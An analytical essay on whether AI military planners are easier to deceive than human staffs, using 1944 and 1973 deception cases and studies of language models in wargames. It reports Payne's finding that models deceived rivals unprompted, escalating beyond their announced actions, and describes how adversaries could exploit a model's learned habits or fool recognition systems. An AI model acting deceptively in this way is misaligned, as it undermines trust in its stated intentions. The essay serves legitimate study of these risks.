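Under full deference, a deceiver also has to fool only the planner. If he instead has to convince both an intelligence chief and a commander, and has an independent 60% chance with each, he succeeds 36% of the time. A planner that he can fool half the time is harder to deceive than either officer alone but easier than both together. Real staffs offer less protection than this calculation suggests, because officers read the same reports and defer to their seniors. In 1944, Hitler's belief was the decisive one, and a subordinate's doubts were of little use if Hitler ignored them. An AI planner might therefore be no easier to deceive than a headquarters run by one stubborn man, though it would be easier to deceive than one in which people argue.

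However, an AI planner can read far more reports than a human staff, and it doesn't get tired weeks into a crisis. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) accepts the advantage in speed and volume but holds that interpreting an adversary's intentions requires human insight. A deception that uses true reports works by making the target misread those intentions.

An AI planner could at least account for possible deception in its estimates. Suppose it estimates a 60% chance of an attack in the north and then detects heavy bombing there, which it expects 80% of the time before a northern attack and 20% of the time before a southern one. Taken at face value, the bombing raises the estimate to 86%. If the planner allows a 50% chance that an enemy preparing to attack in the south would imitate the bombing that precedes a northern attack, the estimate rises only to 71%.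 Officers can reason this way too, but software can keep track of twenty possible explanations at once, while people under pressure tend to settle on one.

An AI planner could also track equipment that the enemy can't put in two places at once. The Allies could use fake landing craft in 1944 partly because German aircraft rarely got a close look. If sensors can tell real craft from dummies, the deceiver has to park real ones opposite the wrong beach, even though the landing needs them elsewhere. Accurate sensors would make deception tie up more scarce equipment without ending it, and a planner that tracks such equipment closely would gain most from this.

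### Geist's argument that AI favours the deceiver

The 50% chance of imitation in the bombing example has to come from something other than the bombing reports. In *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), RAND researcher Edward Geist bases one of his two main arguments on this problem. He was answering people who expected AI to reveal everything on the battlefield. In 1996 the head of the US Air Force predicted that his country would be able to find and target "anything that moves on the surface of the earth", and more recent writers have feared that AI will expose missile launchers and submarines that now survive by hiding.

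Lin (2025) sets out both arguments in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of the book. First, some reports may be wrong or planted, so whoever combines them needs a theory of which ones to ignore. Extra data can't supply that theory, because nobody knows whether the extra data is reliable either.

The second argument comes from computational complexity, the study of how much work a problem requires as it grows. Many different situations could produce the same sensor data. Each new report may rule some of them out, but the planner also has to reconcile it with all the others, and the work can grow faster than any computer can handle. A crude method, for example, would try every combination of true and false reports. A computer checking a billion combinations a second would finish in about a second with 30 reports, but would need more than 36 years with 60.

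Geist also argues that the hider has an advantage in knowledge. A state knows its own forces better than its enemy does, so it can test its tricks against a simulated attack, while the enemy has to plan without knowing which tricks it will meet. He expects AI to be most useful to the hider. Another review, Karadeniz's *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2025), describes Geist's "fog-of-war machines", which would combine AI-generated fakes, spoofed signals and radar deception. A commentary in War on the Rocks had already suggested that AI could help those who hide as much as those who search, or more. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, fog-of-war machines might help keep the peace between nuclear powers, since neither could be sure of destroying the other's missiles in a first strike.

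The best reply, also in Lin's review, is that the complexity result applies to the worst possible battlefield, which a commander may never meet. Even on a difficult battlefield, a computer can often find a nearly optimal answer with far less work. A campaign planner also has an easier task in one respect than a state hunting for submarines. It only has to choose sensibly among a few options, such as holding the reserve or sending it to Calais, rather than find every enemy unit. A rough picture may be enough to make that choice.

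The reply is weaker against a deceiver, who will try to make the battlefield as hard to plan for as he can. Lin notes that approximate methods rely on simplifying assumptions and can give results far from optimal if those assumptions are wrong. An enemy who knew the assumptions would know which ones to try to break. But he would need real forces or convincing fakes to do so, and he might not have enough of either to create anything close to the worst case.

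Geist argues persuasively that AI won't see through every deception. That doesn't show that an AI planner is easier to deceive than a human staff, because officers face the same unreliable reports and can check far fewer combinations. Fog-of-war machines would raise *x*, the extra loss from deferring, only if they worked better on AI planners than on officers. *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles*, an Australian defence paper, gives one reason to think they might. It describes AI as better and much faster than people at finding hidden objects in clutter, but not robust, and possible to fool "through various means".

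### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how language models deceive and misread each other. Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played a copy of itself once.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intended action and then chose its actual one. Each side committed to its action before seeing the other's. The options ranged from surrender to full nuclear war. Payne scored these options on a scale that reached 1,000, but the models saw only verbal descriptions.

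No one instructed the models to deceive, but all three did. Claude's pattern was the most effective. Its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time when they scored below 200, but went further than announced 70% of the time when they scored between 200 and 500. Opponents could see this record but failed to adjust. GPT-5.2 noticed the gap but attributed it to poor self-control rather than deception. A human analyst might make the same error, since people also tend to assume that a rival reasons as they do.

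Claude's forecasts in games without a deadline missed by only 85 points on average, but this accuracy didn't prevent a decisive error in one game with a 12-turn limit. Claude was close to total victory on turn 11. It took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve and expected at most a demonstration of nuclear force, but GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic strike and won.

In another game, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns and then chose a wide campaign of nuclear strikes on the 19th, when Gemini had forecast a conventional offensive. In one other game, GPT-5.2 made a lesser choice, but Gemini had forecast only a threat, despite having written that its opponent's "crying wolf" might hide a real strike. In both games, a random accident built into the simulation then turned GPT-5.2's choice into full nuclear war. Payne is unsure whether GPT-5.2 planned these surprises. They affected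 Gemini much as a classic deception would, because a true record of restraint led it to a wrong forecast.

Deadlines changed the results sharply.

| Model | Wins and losses without a deadline | Wins and losses with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

A rival who knew about GPT-5.2's habit could avoid ultimatums and take what he wanted in small steps. When GPT-5.2 played itself with no deadline, one side lost ground slowly over 40 turns, and neither went beyond nuclear signalling. Against Claude, a rival could behave mildly until the last turn and then strike. A deceiver looks for learned expectations like these, and he could discover them by running such games himself.

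Payne did not test whether an opponent could deliberately exploit these habits. The scenarios set the deadlines, so nobody knows whether a model would respond the same way to a deadline its enemy invented. The sample is also small. If deadlines made no difference, there would be about a 3% chance that all six of GPT-5.2's wins fell in its eight deadline games. That is some evidence that deadlines mattered, but the scenarios with deadlines also had different plots, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the two effects. Newer versions have since replaced all three models and may have different habits.

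Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, object that such games provide data about language models and not about how people behave in a crisis, but a military thinking of obeying a language model needs data about language models. They explain the results by pointing to the published texts from which models learn strategy, which dwell on threats and resolve and contain much less about backing down. Governments also overstate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence requires it. An enemy can read the same texts, and if a planner has learned too much from public bluster, the enemy could bluff it with little effort.

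Payne's games had no human players, so they can't show whether officers would have read the signals better. He cites an earlier study that compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive than the experts and highly susceptible to how the scenario was framed. An enemy that can influence how a situation is presented to an AI planner could exploit that susceptibility, though the simulation didn't test deception.

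### Other tests of deception against language models

No one appears to have published a wargame that tested the same planned deception against both a language model and a human staff. *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026) describes the nearest substitute, a game in which 15 models fought 54 matches on a small map. Each side saw only what its own units and buildings could detect. The models could send each other free messages, and each side's stock of uranium for a bomb was secret, so they could bluff about how close they were to launching.

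The models negotiated a great deal but rarely reached agreements, and only one match ended in an accepted peace. This might mean that they were hard to persuade, or that they ignored honest offers along with dishonest ones. Their errors are more informative. About 58% of their illegal moves came from mistakes about hidden areas or the state of the game, such as giving an order that involved a square they couldn't see. If a model loses track of a board with 91 squares, its maker shouldn't assume that it can follow twenty rival accounts of an enemy's intentions. Ricci's set-up made it harder to keep track of the game by restarting the model each turn with no memory beyond the board, its latest results and the record of messages. A military could give its planner a lasting memory, or a separate program to keep track of the probabilities.

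Ricci warns that the sample is small and unbalanced. The rules also changed while he was collecting it, and the instructions included two tactical hints.

*Perry* (2025) describes a cyber security experiment that did involve deliberate deception. A version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to steal data from a computer network, and succeeded in two of ten trials on an ordinary network and in none of ten under each arrangement of decoys. That difference could easily be luck, but the model also spent about 90% of its commands on the decoys, which is harder to attribute to chance. The decoys were fake resources, so the experiment is better evidence about false objects than about false intentions. It was also an early test of a model that is now old. A planner that spent 90% of its effort on staged threats would have little left for the real one, even if it never reached a plainly wrong conclusion.

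## The Israeli "Concept" of 1973

A headquarters can also mistake a real attack for a staged one. On 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur, Egypt attacked Israel across the Suez Canal and Syria attacked on the Golan Heights. Israeli intelligence had watched most of their preparations but relied on a rule that had once been sound and concluded that they did not mean war. More than 2,600 Israeli soldiers died before the fighting stopped 19 days later. The case shows what can happen when a country relies on a single assessor whose reasoning an enemy can learn.

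### A rule with a good source

Israelis later called the rule "the Concept". According to the Agranat Commission (1974), the state inquiry into the surprise attack, the rule had two parts. The first held that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel and paralyse the Israeli air force on its main airfields. The second held that Syria would launch an all-out attack only together with Egypt.

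The rule was attractive because it is easier to count weapons than to judge intentions. Israel's air force had dominated the 1967 war, in which Israel took the Sinai Peninsula from Egypt and the Golan from Syria. An analyst who accepted the Concept only had to watch for deliveries of long-range bombers or missiles, which Israeli intelligence didn't expect Egypt to have in service before 1975 or 1976. The Concept also assumed that Syria would wait until then, whatever its army appeared to be doing, so an analyst who misjudged Egypt would misjudge Syria too.

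*Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War* (Oren, 2023) traces the rule to Egyptian documents and discussions that Ashraf Marwan passed to Israel. Marwan was a son-in-law of Egypt's late president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, and a close aide to his successor, Anwar Sadat. He was also the best-placed source for the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. If Oren is right, the Concept began as an accurate account of what Egypt's leaders thought, and no check on the source of the information would have exposed a problem.

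Sadat then decided to stop waiting for the means to reconquer all of Sinai. Tovy's *From Maneuvers to War* dates the decision to October 1972. Sadat planned to cross the canal with the forces he had and hold a strip eight to twelve kilometres wide, mostly within reach of anti-aircraft missiles on his own bank. He expected the shock to draw in the superpowers and start negotiations over the rest, and he didn't need bombers for that. Brookings' *The fog of certainty* (2017) describes the Concept more loosely, as a belief that the Arab states would not start a war they could not win. On that wording, the Israelis misjudged what Sadat would count as winning.

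Egypt may already have met the Concept's condition for going to war, which was having weapons that could reach Israeli cities. According to Oren, Egypt had Scud missiles with that range by the early summer of 1973. Israeli analysts argued about whether the missiles had arrived and who controlled them, and concluded that Egypt probably couldn't use them yet. Better information about the Scuds would have corrected that error but would not have revealed that Sadat no longer thought he had to wait for such weapons.

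Some reports did point to Sadat's new aim. ICT's *The Mossad Did Its Part*, by a former Mossad director who was its operations chief in 1973, quotes Sadat telling Soviet leaders in November 1971 that he had to revive the world's interest through a "limited military operation". The article also counts 23 unequivocal warnings from the Mossad's top sources between mid-July 1973 and the war. However, the writer was defending his old service, and Major General Eli Zeira, who headed military intelligence, denied that the Mossad had told him of the new strategy.

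### Exercises and a false alarm

Egypt's army had practised crossing the canal every year since 1968. Edmondson notes that it also called up reservists 22 times in 1973 before the final call-up in late September, varying the numbers, the units and the length of service. An analyst who knew only that all 22 had ended peacefully might use Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary case of each outcome to the record, and put the chance of war after the next one at 1 in 24, or about 4%. But this estimate assumes that every call-up carried the same chance of war, when Egypt decided the purpose of each one.

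In April and May 1973, Israel received reports that Egypt was massing artillery and bridging equipment at the canal and planned to attack around the middle of May. The Israeli army went on high alert, set up a new armoured division and moved supply depots closer to the front. Zeira insisted that war was very unlikely. When no war came, his standing in the army rose.

The May episode was a poor test of Zeira's judgment. If Egypt never intended to attack then, a forecaster could have correctly predicted peace without understanding Sadat. Tovy finds Egypt's intentions unclear. The Mossad veteran writes that the Soviet Union had asked for a postponement, in which case Zeira was right by luck. But the Israelis treated the outcome as a success for the Concept, which made the next warning easier to dismiss.

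Egypt used its autumn exercise, planned for 1 to 7 October, as cover for the real attack. The Soviet army, whose methods Egypt had studied, had disguised its preparations for invading Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 in the same way. Israel knew the exercise's guidelines. The written orders set the goal of conquering all of Sinai within a week. This was plainly beyond Egypt's army, so the orders looked like the script of an exercise. They also fitted Israel's belief that Egypt wanted all of Sinai but wasn't ready to take it.

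Bridges were harder to explain because a convoy carrying them needed hundreds of vehicles. The Egyptians sent convoys to the canal weeks early, hid part of the equipment there and drove back, repeating this several times in different places. On 27 September they called up about 140,000 reservists, and on 4 October they released 20,000 of them, by Edmondson's figure. The army announced on open radio channels, where Israel would hear it, that soldiers could sign up for the pilgrimage to Mecca. Up to the morning of the attack, Israeli lookouts could see Egyptian soldiers swimming and fishing in the canal.

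Most Egyptian officers couldn't have betrayed the plan because they also thought they were on an exercise. Division commanders learned the date on 3 October, and brigade and battalion commanders on 5 October.

### How the signs lost their meaning

Israeli officers found a harmless explanation for nearly everything they saw. Avraham Adan, a general who fought in Sinai, recalled some of these explanations in a memoir that Edmondson quotes.

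| What the Israelis saw | How they read it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes cut into the Egyptian bank of the canal | Israeli forces would find it easier to climb that bank | Edmondson |
| Troops practising a crossing in full view | An army with serious intentions would not train where Israel could watch | Edmondson |
| Egyptian forces massed along the canal | Part of the autumn exercise | Tovy |
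| Syria's army in position for war | A defensive deployment, or preparation for a raid or one-day battle | Tovy |
| Egyptian water hoses cutting through the canal embankment on 6 October | "We still think that it is a training exercise!" | ICT |

The last remark, which the Mossad veteran attributes to the deputy head of military intelligence's collection department, came as the crossing began.

An analyst who trusts a rule too much can discount many warnings in a row. Suppose a sign is ten times as likely before an attack as during an exercise. An analyst who starts with a 20% chance of war should raise it to 71% after seeing the sign. One who trusts the Concept and starts at 1% should raise it only to 9%, which he can still call low. A second, independent sign of the same strength should then take him to about 50%. But if he explains away each sign and returns to 1% before the next, he won't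 get above 9% even after ten signs. Egypt's exercises also made each sign weaker evidence of an attack, since many of the same signs appeared every autumn.

On the night of 4 October, Israel learned that the families of Soviet advisers were leaving Syria, which an Egyptian exercise could not explain. Zeira later testified that their departure troubled him, but he kept to his estimate.

The Agranat Commission criticised Zeira for not using other means that might have revealed more. Later research describes secret listening devices in Egypt, which Zeira regarded as insurance in case the analysts were wrong. Using the devices risked exposing them, and many historians believe he held them back because he thought war unlikely. Zeira denied this. If the historians are right, he would have used his safeguard against errors in the Concept only once he already doubted it.

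### Five analysts out of six

About 24 hours before the attack, military intelligence distributed a review of both fronts, listing many signs that Egypt and Syria had finished preparing for war. By then, five of the six senior analysts of Egyptian and Syrian affairs in the research division thought war certain or highly likely. The political and military leaders who read the review did not know this. They read the conclusion, in its fortieth paragraph, that Egypt had not changed its view of the balance of forces and that the probability of renewed fighting was therefore low.

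Military intelligence wrote the only estimate that went to the chief of staff, the defence minister, the prime minister and the cabinet. The Mossad collected reports but had no authority to carry out research or assessment. Officers in the navy and the northern command thought an attack was coming, but their views didn't reach these leaders.

Zeira changed his estimate at about 4.30 on the morning of 6 October, after new reports that included a warning from Marwan. He now expected an attack at six that evening. It came at about two in the afternoon, nine and a half hours after Zeira's warning. Israel's defence plans were based on having at least a day or two to mobilise the reserves.

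### The Agranat Commission and its critics

The commission's interim report of April 1974 gave three reasons for the intelligence failure. First, the analysts had clung to the Concept after it became obsolete. Second, Zeira had promised that he could always warn of an all-out war early enough to call up the reserves in an orderly way, a promise the commission found groundless. Third, in the last days before the war, his branch had misread many warnings because of its "doctrinaire adherence" to the Concept.

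The army relied on the promise so completely that its planners had prepared no detailed plan for the regular forces alone to stop an attack on both fronts. The commission also thought that the chief of staff, David Elazar, should have recommended a partial mobilisation at the start of that week, and a large one by the morning of 5 October even if Egypt's intentions were still unclear. It recommended removing Elazar, Zeira and Zeira's head of research. Elazar protested that his conduct had been entirely reasonable, according to testimony released decades later and described by Ynetnews.

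The commission treated ministers more leniently, ruling that the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, had no duty to order precautions beyond those his professional advisers recommended. Critics at the time called this a whitewash, as JTA's *Agranat Report Seen as Whitewash of the Political Establishment* recorded. If a government applied the same standard to leaders who used an AI planner, a minister who carried out a disastrous plan could say that he had followed the best advice available, so he would have little reason to look for flaws in the plan beforehand.

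Oren, who has covered Israeli defence for decades, thinks the commission blamed the wrong mistake. He points out that Israel's leaders stopped relying on the "low probability" estimate about 36 hours before the war. They suspected that war might be close and ordered the standing army onto full alert, though commanders didn't fully carry out the order. But they called up no reserves and moved no troops forward, because they were sure that "the regulars will block", as people said at the time. Israel had one division in Sinai facing five. Oren considers this confidence, shared by the generals and Prime Minister Golda Meir's government, the real Concept. It also left them in no hurry to negotiate over the land Israel had taken in 1967.

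The two mistakes reinforced each other. Suppose an unnecessary mobilisation does 1 unit of harm and being caught without reserves does 50. A government should then mobilise as soon as the chance of war passes 2%. If it believes the regulars can hold, and so puts the harm from surprise at only 5 units, it will wait until the chance passes 20%. An estimate of 10%, which most people would call low, justifies mobilising in the first case but not in the second.

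Oren's case is strongest for the last day and a half before the war. A better estimate would have made more difference earlier, since in late September the government would still have had time to send reservists the 250 kilometres to the canal. The Algemeiner's *The Yom Kippur War* (2020) spreads the blame in a similar way, arguing that the General Staff and the politicians also failed to understand the strategic logic of the coming war and prepare for it, and that Israel then comforted itself with the idea that it had found a single fault to fix.

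Wargames that Israel ran between 1969 and 1972 seemed to support its confidence. But their designers took Egypt's goals from the Concept, even in scenarios that began with a surprise attack. The games therefore couldn't show how the army would cope with an enemy who wanted only a narrow strip of land and stopped to defend it.

### How much Egypt knew

Egypt clearly set out to deceive Israel, but it is harder to establish whether Egypt knew the Concept in detail and built the deception around it.

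Tovy thinks Egypt knew the Concept. Israel had no formal document setting out its security doctrine, so Sadat ordered a study of Israeli thinking that drew on what Israeli leaders told the press. They said a great deal, partly because an election was due that October. Egypt then reinforced their beliefs with news items about poorly maintained equipment, quarrels with Syria and plans to use oil as a weapon instead of the army. Israeli newspapers repeated these stories, which let Egypt check that they were working. An enemy could therefore learn the central rule behind Israel's assessments, at least in outline, without stealing any documents.

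Much of this account rests on memoirs and on books by Egyptian officers, who had reason to present a lucky success as a clever one. Ahram Online's *Strategic deception in the October War*, an Egyptian account, presents the surprise as the result of a masterful and deliberate plan. The relevant archives remain closed, and Tovy can't say whether Egypt's talks with American officials that year were part of the deception or a sincere alternative to war. The foreign minister who took part in the talks knew nothing of the deception.

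Sadat's best-known signal is similarly ambiguous. In July 1972 he expelled thousands of Soviet advisers, and Israel concluded that his army was too weak to fight. He later wrote that this misreading "in fact served my strategy", but he may have benefited from the error without having planned it. Annual exercises and secrecy would also have helped Egypt against an enemy with quite different beliefs. Sadat's plan needed Israel to be unready, but according to Oren, if Israel had mobilised, he could have called off the attack, mocked the Israelis for panicking and waited for another chance.

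Marwan's loyalty is the most disputed point. If he worked for Sadat throughout, Egypt may have planted the Concept or kept it alive, and would certainly have known what it was. Zeira blamed the Mossad for trusting a double agent, which Brookings' *How Israel ignored its most valuable spy* treats as an attempt to excuse his own branch. The historian Ahron Bregman, interviewed for King's College London's *The Spy Who Fell to Earth*, also doubts that Marwan was what the Israelis believed. In September 2025 an investigation in the Israeli newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth called him the "spearhead of the Egyptian deception", according to Egypt Today's *Israeli media says Ashraf Marwan was ‘spearhead of Egyptian deception’* (2025). Ynetnews' *Egypt praises 1973 Yom Kippur war spy after Israeli report* reports that the investigation used previously unseen intelligence files and found that he had passed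 false alerts to Israel before the war.

*A Question of Loyalty*, however, examines the arguments that Marwan was a double agent and finds them groundless. The CIA's review of *The Angel*, Uri Bar-Joseph's book about him, found the case for a genuine spy convincing. His warning on the eve of the war led Israel to start mobilising, but this doesn't prove he was genuine, since Garbo, Britain's double agent, also tried to give the Germans a late warning of the Normandy landings. Marwan's false alerts are inconclusive too, because an honest spy would have passed on dates that Sadat set and then changed.

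Egypt could exploit the Concept whichever account is true. A genuine spy had given Israel a correct report, and Sadat made it misleading by changing his plans. He didn't have to forge anything about his air force, which did lack the bombers.

### Claims of a repeat in 2023

Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza on 7 October 2023, fifty years and a day after the 1973 war began, and Israel was again unprepared. ICGS, an Israeli research centre, compares the two surprises, but it assumes that Marwan was Sadat's agent and helped create the Concept. The 2023 surprise would repeat the error of 1973 only if Israeli intelligence had a comparable rule about when Hamas would fight, the evidence for that rule was out of date, and Hamas knew of the rule and used it.

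### What carries over to an AI planner

Egypt had to keep only one office convinced, just as a rival would have to mislead only one planner if a command fully deferred to it. Running several copies of that planner would not help, because they would all apply the same rule. After the war, Israel gave the Mossad and the foreign ministry analytical duties so that leaders would no longer depend on a single estimate. A military could imitate this by having separate teams build planners from different data, but someone would still have to decide what to do when the planners' recommendations conflicted.

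Israel's leaders did not fully defer to the official estimate in 1973, and this gave them a little protection. On 5 October they took some precautions that went beyond what it called for. If the estimate had automatically determined the orders, the army would have done nothing until Zeira changed his mind early the next morning.

But the assessor, Zeira, was human. The commission described him as an officer of outstanding intellectual ability, and he held to a rule as stubbornly as any program could. That lowers any reasonable estimate of *x*, the extra loss from deferring to a machine. Five analysts in the research division had the right answer, but the leaders never heard it. Software could at least have reported how divided the analysts were, and it would have had no reputation from the spring to defend.

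People can also drop a mistaken assumption in time. Before the 1967 war, Zeira's predecessor, Aharon Yariv, believed that Egypt was too tied down by a war in Yemen to fight Israel. According to Brookings, he abandoned that belief only days before the war, when he saw how Egypt had deployed its air force.

An AI planner could have learned the Concept without anyone writing it down. If its training data covered the years between 1967 and the autumn of 1973, that data would have included repeated canal exercises that ended peacefully, and no Egyptian invasion of Sinai while Egypt lacked long-range bombers. Israeli analysts could state their rule in two sentences, so a colleague could ask whether Sadat still believed it. If the same rule were learned by a neural network, it might be spread across billions of weights, and nobody would know to question it.

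## Whether an opponent can create situations the planner was not trained for

In 1973 Israel's analysts saw a military build-up that looked familiar but had a new purpose. An enemy can also present a planner with something absent from its training, such as a new weapon or way of fighting. Both are examples of distribution shift, in which the conditions a system faces in use differ from those it was trained on.

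Training adjusts a network until it makes few errors on the examples it has. It does not penalise errors in situations missing from those examples, so it does not train the network to give a sensible answer there. Two planners could give the same orders for every past campaign and opposite orders in the next one. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues call the resulting drop in performance brittleness, and note that changes a person would think irrelevant can cause it.

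### Few real wars and many imagined ones

The Correlates of War project, a standard academic dataset, lists 95 wars between states from 1816 to 2007. KataGo's current training run has produced about a million games of Go for each of those wars. A situation that arises in one war in a hundred has a 38% chance of being absent from a record of 95 wars. Most of the wars came before satellites and guided missiles. If only ten are modern enough to be useful, even a situation that arises in one war in ten has a 35% chance of being absent.

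The thousands of decisions in a single war share the same weapons, terrain and commanders, so they provide less variety than the same number of decisions from different wars. Language models are also trained on histories, memoirs and doctrine, but historians can only guess what would have happened if generals had given different orders.

Developers can fill gaps in the planner's training with simulated wars. Roboticists often vary friction, weight and lighting at random in a simulator, in the hope that the real world will look like one more variation. A military could do the same with missile ranges, reload times and the morale of reservists. But the simulator can vary only what its designers wrote into it. If they included a setting for the number of tanks but none for cheap drones that hunt individual soldiers, even a million simulated wars would contain no such drones. Israel's wargames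 before 1973 similarly left out aims that Egypt might have had.

Testing can hide a planner's weakness in unfamiliar situations. Simmons-Edler and colleagues imagine a weapon whose developers train it on data from many climates but test it only in temperate Europe. As they adjust it to improve its results there, it may come to perform badly in the tropics, even though its training data included them. Developers who kept adjusting a planner after the same annual exercise could make this mistake while its scores rose every year. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend stress-testing military AI on realistic simulated ranges. This would help most if the ranges were designed by people who don't train the planner.

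### Novelty that an enemy holds back

Some new situations arise without anyone planning them, such as an epidemic that spreads through both armies or a government that falls in the middle of a campaign, and these may hurt either side. But an opponent who prepares something new and keeps it hidden can choose to use it when and where it will do the most harm.

An opponent may also be able to test new methods on a copy of the planner and choose one that makes it fail. Suppose the planner goes badly wrong in 5% of unfamiliar situations. An opponent who picks one new method blindly has a 5% chance of causing such a failure. If he tests ten independent methods on an accurate copy, he has about a 40% chance of finding at least one that works. Without a copy, he can still create unfamiliar situations, but he can't tell in advance whether the planner will fail in them.

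Electronic warfare offers a precedent. An aircraft's warning receiver detects radar pulses and compares their frequency, length and spacing with a library of known radars. Militaries build these libraries by eavesdropping on each other in peacetime. Radar designers respond by including settings that crews seldom or never use before a war, which American doctrine calls wartime reserve modes. When a crew switches to one, the enemy's receiver may misidentify the radar as harmless, or the jammer may respond ineffectively.

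Armed forces evidently think it worth keeping some equipment modes secret so that an enemy's equipment will not recognise them, although how well particular modes work is mostly secret. The method works best against equipment that relies on a fixed library of known signals. In 2012 DARPA began the Adaptive Radar Countermeasures programme to build equipment that could work out a response to an unfamiliar radar during flight. A planner that could adapt during a campaign would similarly make unfamiliar strategies less effective against it.

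A new way of conducting a campaign is also much harder to hide than a new radar setting. Engineers can test a radar in a shielded room, and one crew can switch it to a new mode. A new method of crossing a river or supplying an army may require thousands of soldiers to practise outdoors, where enemy satellites can observe them.

### Cardboard boxes, tyres and unexpected manoeuvres

In *Four Battlegrounds*, Scharre describes how eight US Marines evaded a robot's detection system by behaving in ways it had not been trained on. DARPA engineers had spent several days teaching the system to recognise people by having it watch the Marines walk around. They then put the robot in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged the Marines to reach it undetected. All eight succeeded, including two who somersaulted for 300 metres, two who hid under a cardboard box, and one who walked up disguised as a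 small fir tree.

A human sentry would probably have noticed Marines giggling inside a box. But this was an informal test of a system trained on only a few days of examples. Its developers could have added boxes and somersaults to the training data the following week, and the Marines would then have had to find another way to avoid detection.

The tyres on Russian bombers are a less clear case. Satellite images from 2023 showed rows of car tyres on the wings and fuselages of aircraft parked at Engels air base. Some observers thought the tyres were meant to protect against small drones, and others thought they were meant to confuse missiles that compare sensor images with a stored picture of the target. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, supported the second explanation, saying that many computer vision models have trouble recognising an aircraft with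 tyres on its wings. Her statement makes it plausible that tyres could confuse such missiles, but it doesn't establish why the Russians put them there or that any missile missed because of them.

According to Defense One, Chinese military writers urge planners to study how an enemy's algorithms make decisions and then manoeuvre in unexpected ways, to upset the patterns those algorithms learned to favour. The stated aim is still to make sensors and models misidentify targets, although the method sounds closer to strategy. Defense One reports no exercise in which unusual manoeuvre alone defeated an AI system.

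All three cases therefore concern recognising objects, where anyone standing nearby can see the right answer. When choosing a strategy, even experienced officers may disagree about what a general's odd move means, so the gap between a person and a machine could be smaller than it was at the traffic circle. The closest example for planning is still Rosen and Anderson-Samways' hypothetical doctrine-following system.

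Recognition failures can still affect a planner through its inputs. If a brigade moves under a cover the detectors weren't trained on, the move won't appear in the planner's inputs. A human staff relying on the same detectors would miss it too, so the failure would add to *x*, the extra loss from deferring, only if an officer would have looked at the original pictures and noticed something strange.

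### Learning new rules in ARC-AGI-3

Until recently, sceptics could cite puzzles such as those in ARC-AGI-3 as evidence that AI handles novelty badly. The benchmark is a collection of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to find out what each action does, work out the goal and then reach it. People can solve all of the games, but when the benchmark appeared in March 2026, The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1%.

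ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% on 3 September, on games that the foundation doesn't publish. Astra was run with the foundation's standard harness, the software that shows the model the game and passes back its moves. With that harness, a model remembers only what it writes in its notes. Astra scored 99.9% with another harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories.

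| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | With reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | about 0.5% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (company's own test) |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

A change in scoring explains little of this rise. The foundation first compared models with the second-best human player on each level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, from April, explains that one unlucky early choice could ruin a score under that method, and the foundation now uses the median player who finished the level. GPT-5.5 still scored only 0.43% after the change, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

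Memory made a large difference to scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's improvement to preserving its reasoning and condensing old material. However, the 38.3% is nearly five times the official 7.8%, so the tripling in the title must start from a different baseline, and the two figures in the table may not be strictly comparable. Astra's results are easier to compare. On the standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning was allowed. With its reasoning preserved, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting. A military that restarted its planner before each decision, perhaps for security, could lose much of the planner's ability to learn what the enemy was doing.

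Astra also learned quickly. With its reasoning preserved, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. In a separate test where it could write its own programs, it played a maze game with guards and moving patrols, and wrote one program to predict the patrols and another to check those predictions against what happened. If a planner could do this with an enemy's new method of attack, it might adapt sooner than a human staff, and novelty would then lower *x*.

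However, the patrols in that game follow fixed rules, and nobody moves them in response to Astra's predictions. ARC Prize cautions that the games have a narrow scope and deterministic, closed-ended rules and goals. A player can find out at once what an action does by trying it, but a general can't sacrifice a division to find out what a new weapon does. Even if he did, he might not know whether the weapon or bad luck had destroyed it. The human comparison came from about 500 members of the public, who had no special experience of puzzles or war.

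It is also unclear how new the games still were to the later models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, so the company could have trained it on similar puzzles, though nobody has shown that it did. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games built by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by much less. It stated the hidden rules of a game with familiar mechanics before making its first move, but did worse than its predecessor in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

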